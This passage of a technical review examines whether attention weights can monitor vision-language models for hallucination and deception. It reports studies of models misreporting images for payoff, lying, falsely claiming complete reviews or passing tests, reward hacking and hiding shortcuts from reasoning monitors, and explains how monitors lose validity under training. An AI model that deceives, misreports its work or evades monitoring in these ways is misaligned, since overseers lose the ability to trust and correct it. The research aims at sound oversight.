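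It isn't clear how many hallucinations begin in the encoder. In the experiment with five-legged animals, a classifier could detect the extra leg from the encoder's output, so that error seems to have arisen later. Che and colleagues compared removing the same patches from the photograph, the encoder's output and the language model's input. The share of captions containing a hallucinated object was similar in all three cases, between 38.8% and 40.4%. They conclude that the problem comes from the image and has little to do with the encoder or the adapter. But removing a misleading patch at any stage keeps it from the language model, so the results would probably be similar even if the error began in the encoder.

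A second model with a different image encoder could catch some of these errors, and Che and colleagues suggest adding one to EAZY. The second model would help only if it didn't misread the same fruit.

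## Can attention expose a description the model knows to be false?

A hallucination detector looks for words that the model didn't get from its input. But a model that knowingly misdescribes its input must have processed the evidence first. The letting agent's model lists a microwave although it represents the counter as bare, so it must have processed the counter at some point, and its attention to the photograph may look normal. A monitor that flags weak or scattered attention to the image will tend to miss the false description.

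### A false number that depends on the picture

In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) gave small vision-language models an incentive to misreport a circle's position. Each picture showed a red circle above an axis labelled from 0 to 20. According to the prompt, a client who couldn't see the picture would move to whatever number the model reported, and the model's simulated payoff would be highest if the client ended up three units to a particular side of the circle. For example, if the circle is at 8 and that side is the right, the honest report is 8, but reporting 11 earns the most.

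When Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to write down its reading before its report, it read all 120 pictures correctly and then reported the paid number for 117 of them. When it gave only the report, it chose the paid number for 87. In another version, the prompt added that the client wanted the true position, and the model still reported the paid number 116 times. The behaviour depended heavily on wording. When the true position was given as text, the number of paid reports ranged from 7 to 120 out of 120 across five paraphrases of the payment sentence. Hasani Balyani makes no claim about the model's intent.

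The false numbers depend on the picture as much as honest ones would. If the circle moved from 8 to 12, the paid report would change from 11 to 15. Masking the circle would probably show that it influenced the report, so a monitor based on influence would rate the false number as grounded.

### When a lie could look different

A model has to read the evidence before it can knowingly lie about it, but it doesn't have to read it while writing the false word. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The chat format inserts a few tokens that carry no content between the question and the answer. At these tokens, the logit lens already showed the false answers "Sydney" and "Melbourne".

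Huan and colleagues then blocked attention between selected tokens to see which blocks disrupted the lie. The formatting tokens took information from the subject of the question around layer 10 and from the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer took the result from the formatting tokens around layer 13. A monitor that reads attention only at the step that produces "Sydney" could therefore miss the attention to both the question and the instruction.

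A monitor that also reads the earlier steps might detect unusual attention to an instruction. This helps little when the instruction openly asks for a lie, because anyone who can read the attention weights can usually read the prompt. An instruction such as "present the flat at its best" is harder to judge, because a model writing an honest description would also attend to it. And if training has taught the model to lie, the prompt may contain no such instruction.

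A lie can also build on details the model has already made up. Once the letting agent's model has written "microwave", it may add that the microwave has a digital timer, a detail it can only get from the caption prefix or from patterns learned in training. A detector such as the Prelim Attention Score might flag "timer", but it would do so for the same reason that it flags a hallucination, so the flag wouldn't show that the model had represented the counter as bare.

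A model that represents the truth may not use that representation when it writes. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced photographs with black images and asked nine vision-language models questions about them. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the model invented an answer even though the black image had changed its predictions and made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable. Human annotators judged that 80% of these answers gave no sign that the image was blank. A linear probe on each model's hidden states distinguished blank images from real ones almost perfectly, but Hong and Quan caution that the models may not use this information. These cases come close to deception as defined here, though the models may only have a habit of answering whatever the user asks.

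### Reading a warning and denying it

Strong attention to a piece of evidence, followed by a statement that denies it, looks like the clearest sign of a lie. Suppose a model summarises a server log of 200 lines, and line 120 reads "WARNING: nightly backup failed". If the model spread its attention evenly, each line would get 0.005 of it. When the model writes "no" in "The log contains no warnings", line 120 gets 0.30. The same attention could occur in at least four situations:

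| What line 120 contains | Why the model writes "no warnings" |
|---|---|
| The backup warning | It follows an instruction to hide problems |
| The backup warning | It gives the usual answer for such logs |
| The backup warning, followed by a successful retry on line 121 | It leaves out a problem that no longer exists |
| "Warnings: 0" | The statement is correct |

Checking the content of line 120 identifies the correct statement, and checking the next line identifies the harmless one. But the first two cases have the same log, the same report and the same attention to the warning, so none of these can tell them apart. The second case is an ordinary error, like the wrong count on the altered Audi logo.

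Omissions are even harder to interpret, because any summary leaves out most of what the model read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files and asked AI agents to review them. When every line needed to identify a defect had entered the agent's context, the agent reported the defect only 83.2% of the time, although the prompts gave it no reason to hide anything.

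At that rate, accidental omissions would far outnumber deliberate ones. Suppose 1,000 reviews each involve one defect that the agent has read, and the agent deliberately conceals 5 of them. If it misses 16.8% of the other defects, that makes 167 accidental omissions. Suppose the agent attends strongly to the defect in half of these and in all five concealments. The monitor would then raise about 89 alarms, of which only 5, or 6%, would be for concealment.

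A better test is to change the model's incentive and see whether its report changes. Without the payment for a false number, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported the true position for all 120 pictures, so an inability to read them can't explain its false reports. For the server log, an operator could delete the instruction that tells the model to make the system look healthy, then run the summary again. If the warning then appears reliably, the instruction caused the omission. This test doesn't need attention weights, but the operator has to guess what the incentive is. If the incentive comes from training, the operator can't remove it by editing the prompt.

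### Can attention predict deception?

At least one study has used attention weights to predict deception, though only in text. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, in five situations where deception would give them an advantage. In one, a car seller knows about defects that the buyer doesn't know about. In another, a job candidate can claim a better offer than they have. The prompts never asked the models to deceive, and the facts of each situation determined whether an answer counted as deceptive.

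Merrill and Srivastava looked for the point in the reasoning at which a model became likely to deceive. They kept the reasoning up to sentence k, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted the share of deceptive endings, p(k). The change caused by one sentence is

$$\Delta_k = p(k) - p(k-1)$$

If 20% of the endings are deceptive before a sentence and 70% after it, the change is 0.5. Any rise above 0.3 counted as a commitment to deceive.

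They then trained classifiers to detect these sentences. The attention features measured how strongly the last token of a sentence attended to that sentence rather than to earlier text, how concentrated its attention was, and how both had changed since the previous sentence. They trained each classifier on four situations and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model | Words of the sentence | Hidden state | Attention | Attention and compressed hidden state |
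|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.2 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 70.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 75.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.2 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |

Attention did about as well as the hidden state and clearly better than the words. Where the attention went and how this changed from one sentence to the next mattered more than how concentrated it was.

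The features may partly detect decisions in general, because attention also predicted sharp turns towards honesty, with an AUROC of 66 to 71%. They may also reflect a sentence's position, since commitments to deceive came on average 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning and the main comparison has no baseline that uses only position. The method also can't catch deception that develops gradually. Only 16 to 58% of the deceptive answers, depending on the model, had a sentence that raised the rate by more than 0.3. In one of the situations, guiding someone through a maze, any move off the shortest path counted as deceptive, so some of those moves may have been navigation mistakes.

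### Heads and hidden states

Other studies have found attention heads that matter for lying, but they mostly work with the heads' outputs, not their attention weights. When Huan and colleagues switched off 12 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model to lie, it gave false answers no more often than when it hadn't been asked to lie. Merrill and Srivastava replaced the outputs of 0.8 to 8.3% of the heads with outputs from honest reasoning. This made the deceptive sentence 31 to 77% less probable in situations they hadn't used to choose the heads.

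A head can matter for lying without being a lie detector. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked heads by how much their outputs differed between true and false statements, and again by how much they differed when a user's stated opinion was right or wrong. Across the twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads were on both lists. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate at which the model agreed with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy in judging facts. These heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which also appears when the model honestly evaluates a false claim, so a detector based on them would flag honest evaluations as well as lies.

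Probes on hidden states are a more direct way to detect deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments. The probes were no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason.

The training examples determine what such a probe learns. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of examples that differ only in the character the system prompt assigns to the model, so a probe trained on them might detect the assigned character instead of the lie. The paper also tests an "attention probe", which learns its own weights for combining the hidden states of different tokens and doesn't read the model's attention weights.

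Probes can also detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three sets of tasks. Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the hidden states that accompanies reward hacking. Its probes detected cases that a language model had missed when reading the written reasoning.

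A detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct when misconduct is this common than when deception is rare. If half the runs involved reward hacking, and a detector caught 80% of those but wrongly flagged 25% of honest runs, 76% of its alarms would be correct.

Nobody appears to have measured attention weights while a vision-language model misreports an image that it has read correctly. Hasani Balyani's pictures would suit such an experiment because they come with a control version, in which the prompt tells the model to report the circle's position plus or minus three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did this correctly for all 120 pictures. In both versions the model reads 8 and writes 11, but only the paid version gives it a motive to distort the number it gives the client. A monitor for deception would have to distinguish the two versions, so detecting that the reported number differs from the one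 in the picture would not be enough.

### "I checked the whole file"

A model can also make false claims about what it read. If an agent says that it checked a whole file but never opened it, the record of its actions is enough to refute the claim, without attention data. Smyth and colleagues used such records to test twelve models on five kinds of review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

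Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

Records can refute other claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log showed only text searches in the test files. But the record has to be complete, so if the agent passed part of the work to another agent, the operator also needs that agent's log.

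A record can rarely confirm that a model checked something. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had entered the agent's context. In 17.8% of the runs that passed this test for every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Even if every line had entered the context, the record wouldn't show that the model looked for problems in them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that agents can similarly report a broader result than their work supports. For example, an agent may start a program with a mock client and then report that the program works. A faithful report would add that the agent hasn't checked startup in the real application.

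When the text is in the context, attention can help refute a claim about it, because attention is better at ruling out influence than at establishing it. For example, an agent might load a 400-line file and claim to have considered line 350. If almost no information passed from that line to any later token, in any layer, the claim is probably false. Heavy attention to line 350 would suggest that the model processed the line, but not that it judged the line correctly.

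### Can the model report on itself?

An operator could ask the model what it read, but the reliability of the answer depends on how well the model can report its own processing. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this ability in 2025 by inserting concepts into a model's hidden states, and that the model could sometimes detect and describe them. Later studies have had mixed results.

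In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 50.07%, equivalent to guessing. A linear probe detected the change with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models Ferrara tested it on, so the information was present in those models. A model trained specifically for this task answered almost perfectly.

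Other models do better on a different task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's hidden states for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% at the seventh. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. A linear probe could often find the altered sentence even in a network with random weights. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the task may be easy and that success doesn't imply wider access to the model's own computation.

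The reports may also reflect only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these cases as changes to their internal states.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that the most advanced models have some privileged access to their own behaviour, though this varies between models and tasks. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its choices helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Some of the explanations were still highly misleading.

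None of these experiments tests whether a model can say which lines of a file it took into account. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could learn with the same or less effort. An agent's statement that it opened a file usually fails this standard, because the operator can read the same log.

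## Would the signal survive training and changes in model design?

Researchers have tested attention monitors mostly on models whose attention nobody had deliberately changed. But developers do change attention, usually to reduce hallucinations. A signal that predicts errors can stop doing so once someone optimises it directly, because a measurement can often improve without any improvement in what it measures.

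Suppose a developer rewards a model for attending to the photograph. When the model writes "microwave" about a kitchen that has none, the image's average share of attention in layers 5 to 18 rises from 0.09 to 0.15, which raises the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR) from 1.26 to 2.10. The reward and the SVAR are the same wherever in the image the extra attention falls. If it falls on the bare counter, the model may stop writing the word. If it falls on a background patch with a tiny value vector, the output hardly changes, and a monitor that flags SVAR below 1.5 would now accept a caption that is still false.

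Training can also stop a model's attention from reflecting what the model used, without making the model less accurate. The 2019 experiments with alternative attention showed this for small classifiers.

### Adjusting attention while the model writes

Some methods change the attention weights during generation, without training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, first looked for the heads that contribute most to hallucinations by switching off individual heads and measuring how much the probability of hallucinated words fell. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text received 5.1 times as much attention as the image in the 20 heads with the largest effect, and 1.5 times as much in the 20 with the smallest.

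Their method, AIR, acts on the 20 most sensitive heads. When one of them attends too much to text, AIR multiplies its weights on text tokens by 0.1 and its weights on image tokens by 3.5. A separate step makes the weights more even. With both steps, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.8% to 28.8%. Rescaling alone lowered it to 32.1%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, also rose from 27.6 to 32.0.

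AIR could disturb a monitor calibrated on the original model. In a sensitive head with 5.1 times as much weight on text as on the image, the image's share is 0.16. AIR's rescaling would raise that share by 0.71, to 0.87, if the weights still add up to 1. If all 20 heads were in layers 5 to 18, SVAR would rise by 20 × 0.71/32, or about 0.44. Jiang and colleagues found an average gap of 0.45 between real and hallucinated words, so the average hallucinated word would score about as high after AIR as the average real word did before it.

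A new threshold would solve this if the scores of real words rose equally. Even then, a smaller share of the alarms would be right, because the model makes fewer errors. AIR reduced the share of hallucinated objects from 13.7% to 8.6%. For a detector that catches 80% of hallucinated words and wrongly flags 25% of correct ones, that reduction would lower the share of correct alarms from 34% to 23%.

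The calibration method of Fazli and colleagues could change the order of the scores as well as their level. It gives the model a meaningless image to find out which image tokens attract attention regardless of content, then evens out the attention accordingly. When the model's highest next-word probability p is below a threshold, the method also multiplies the pre-softmax attention to the image by

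$$\lambda = \lambda_{\min}\, p + \lambda_{\max}\,(1 - p)$$

If the minimum is 1 and the maximum is, say, 2, a word with a probability of 0.3 gets a factor of 1.7. Hallucinated words tend to have low probabilities, so they get the largest increase. A monitor that treats low attention to the image as a warning sign might rate them as safer than correct words. The factor itself could serve as a warning, but it contains no information beyond the output probability. The method's hallucination rate was on average 4% lower than the best competing method's on CHAIR and 1.8% lower on AMBER.

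*VEGAS* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes where in the image the model attends by replacing the language model's attention over the image in the middle layers with a map from the image encoder, which focuses more tightly on the main objects. With VEGAS, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object fell from 43.8% to 24.8%.

The encoder's map depends only on the photograph, so in the altered layers, a real "oven" and an invented "microwave" would spread their attention over the image in almost the same way. A detector based on that spread couldn't distinguish them.

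VEGAS is meant to preserve the image's total share of the attention by keeping the average pre-softmax score the same. But a more focused map with the same average can receive a larger share, which would raise SVAR too. For example, two patches with scores of 0 contribute e⁰ + e⁰ = 2 to the softmax's total, while scores of 2 and −2 contribute e² + e⁻² ≈ 7.5. A monitor could avoid both problems by reading the model's original attention, which is still available because VEGAS also calculates the original prediction and blends it with the altered one.

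Nobody appears to have re-tested an attention monitor on a model adjusted in any of these ways. The remaining hallucinations may be harder for a monitor to detect, because they are the ones that the change in attention did not prevent.

### Rewarding attention during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model by having it write several answers to the same question, scoring them with a formula, and making the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, but some researchers now add a reward based on the model's attention.

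*From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) bases its extra reward on the ratio of attention on image tokens to attention on the system prompt. Rewarding the image's total share of attention would favour short answers, because that share falls as the text gets longer. If attention spreads evenly over 576 image tokens and 40 system tokens, the ratio is 14.4 however long the text is. A model could still raise the ratio by attending more to a background patch that contributes nothing to its answer.

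Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, reduce this risk by rewarding attention to the relevant region. They use images with marked objects and calculate

$$r = \tanh\left(\log \frac{a}{v}\right)$$

where a is the average attention per token in the region that the question concerns, and v is the average over the whole image. The reward is 0 when the two are equal, 0.6 when a is twice v, and 0.8 when it is three times v. The calculation uses the last layer and only the 30% of generated tokens at which the model was least certain.

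Their total reward has only one other part, for correct formatting, and doesn't reward correct answers. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 65.7, though its score on one of them fell slightly. Training the model to attend to the right region apparently helped it answer correctly.

However, accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to attention. Ou and colleagues also reduced the attention weights on the relevant region while Qwen3-VL-8B answered 100 randomly chosen questions about images. Its accuracy was 14% with normal weights, 11% with half, 10% with a tenth and 3% with none. With so few questions, the differences between the first three results could be due to chance. But a small amount of attention often seems to have been enough, so a monitor shouldn't assume that a region with twice the weight had twice the influence.

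*Faithful-MR1* (2026) combines attention with ablation. In its first stage, the model learns to produce a special token before it starts reasoning, and training pushes this token to place 80% of its attention on the marked evidence in the last four layers. A heat map for this token could therefore look convincing even if the model then ignores the evidence.

The second stage masks the evidence and measures how much the prediction of each word in the answer changes. Words whose predictions change a lot count as dependent on the image. An answer gets the extra reward if it is correct and these words attend to the image more than twice as much as the other words do. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 51.3, compared with 47.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same examples.

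This second reward might even make attention a better signal, because it ties high attention to words that depend on the image. Tutek and Šnajder similarly trained text classifiers so that their predictions depended more on attention. But an average benchmark score doesn't show whether the signal improved. Researchers would need to run a hallucination detector on the model before and after training, and nobody seems to have published such a test for any of these attention rewards.

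*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) applies its attention reward to a small set of heads, alongside rewards for the answer and its format. A monitor could use the remaining heads instead, but they wouldn't be fully independent of the training, because it can change the hidden states that all the heads in a layer receive.

### A parallel from written reasoning

Developers can also monitor a model by searching its written reasoning for signs that it is taking shortcuts instead of doing the task. To estimate how training on this reasoning affects this signal, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

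Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

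The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 initial shortcuts, if their number grew in line with those features of the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that counted shortcut-related terms would have shown a large improvement, even though the model took more shortcuts and hid about four times as many. Something similar could happen if a developer rewarded a model for triggering fewer alarms in an attention monitor. The model might hallucinate less, or its attention might change in a way the monitor no longer recognises.

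The parallel is weaker for the attention rewards researchers have used so far. These rewards encourage attention to the image and don't penalise the model when a monitor raises an alarm. Most also reward correct answers, which limits how much reward a model can gain from attention alone.

A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, though, information from the photograph can reach the caption only through attention, so a model that uses the photograph can't stop attending to it altogether. It could still take the information through other heads or at earlier tokens, where a monitor that reads only the current step would miss it.

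The pressure on attention may also be less direct. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of the words a model writes, including its written reasoning, and changes attention only as a side effect. The first stage of *Faithful-MR1* is an exception, because it trains the attention weights directly. It is unknown how quickly either kind of training would weaken a monitor.

### When the weights are missing or mean something else

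Fast attention code never stores the weights, but this is manageable for captions. When the sequence is 700 tokens long, the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B produce about 717,000 weights for one new word, or 1.4 megabytes at two bytes each. The model normally keeps the keys of earlier tokens in memory, so a monitor can recalculate an object word's weights from those keys and the word's query. It can then save only the totals it needs, which for SVAR means 14 numbers per word.

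A change in the attention mechanism is harder to work around. Some recent models replace the softmax in most of their layers with linear attention. In its simplest form, the output is

$$\sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q$$

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the current query, so the layer can store it as a single matrix and update it with each new token. The products of query and key act as weights, but they can be negative and don't add up to 1. For example, with products of 2, −1 and 0.5, the first token's "share" would be 133%. Many versions also fade or overwrite older information. These layers have no direct equivalent of the attention shares that some detectors use.

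Mixing the two kinds of layer also makes it harder to rule out influence, which is the best use of attention as evidence. Suppose 24 of a model's 32 layers use linear attention and 8 use full attention. Even if the vectors that the 8 full-attention layers add from the photograph were close to zero, the photograph could still have influenced the caption through the other 24 layers.

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but applies it only to a selection of earlier tokens. Tokens outside the selection can't influence the word directly in that layer, which makes them easier to rule out. But the image's share of attention also depends on which tokens the layer selects. If attention is spread evenly over 576 image tokens and 130 text tokens, the image gets 82%. If it is spread evenly over a selection of 64 tokens, only 16 of which are image tokens, the image gets 25%, so a threshold set for one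 design would be meaningless in the other.

Users of closed commercial models usually receive only the text. The company could run an attention monitor and publish its scores, but outsiders couldn't check them directly. They can still run ablations on the input, for example by covering the counter in the photograph, requesting several new captions and counting how often "microwave" appears.

### Keeping a monitor valid

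The simplest protection is to keep the monitor's score out of training, which means not using it to reward the model, choose between versions or filter training data. If a team compares 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it may be choosing the version whose errors the monitor misses. Using the monitor to filter training captions carries a similar risk. The score also stops being an independent check once it guides the writing, as when Lookback Lens picks the best of eight candidate passages. Developers who want to reward attention can monitor the model with another signal, such as its output probabilities.

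The team also has to validate the monitor again after each update, including a new system prompt, image resolution or steering method. This requires freshly labeled captions from the updated model and a comparison with word position and a blank image. The test should also vary the prompt, since asking for the least obvious objects first defeated some detectors.

Measuring how many hallucinations a monitor catches takes more labeling as models hallucinate less. If a monitor catches about 80% of hallucinated words, the team needs roughly 200 such words to measure that rate to within 6 percentage points. To find that many at the 8.6% hallucination rate that Sun and colleagues achieved, the team would have to label about 2,300 object words.

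Ablation tests can reveal a change that accuracy alone might not show. The team can randomly sample object words, including words the monitor didn't flag, then mask parts of the image and compare the effects with the attention-based estimates. Using learned coefficients for each head, Kang, Han and colleagues reached a rank agreement of about 0.7. If an update lowered this to 0.4, the level they found for averaged attention, the estimates would no longer be good evidence of influence, even if the detector's AUROC stayed the same.

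The ablations need to differ from any used in training. *Faithful-MR1* masks the marked evidence to decide which answers to reward, so repeating that masking would not independently test the model it trained. The team could instead edit the photograph to replace a microwave with a toaster, then check whether the caption changes to match.
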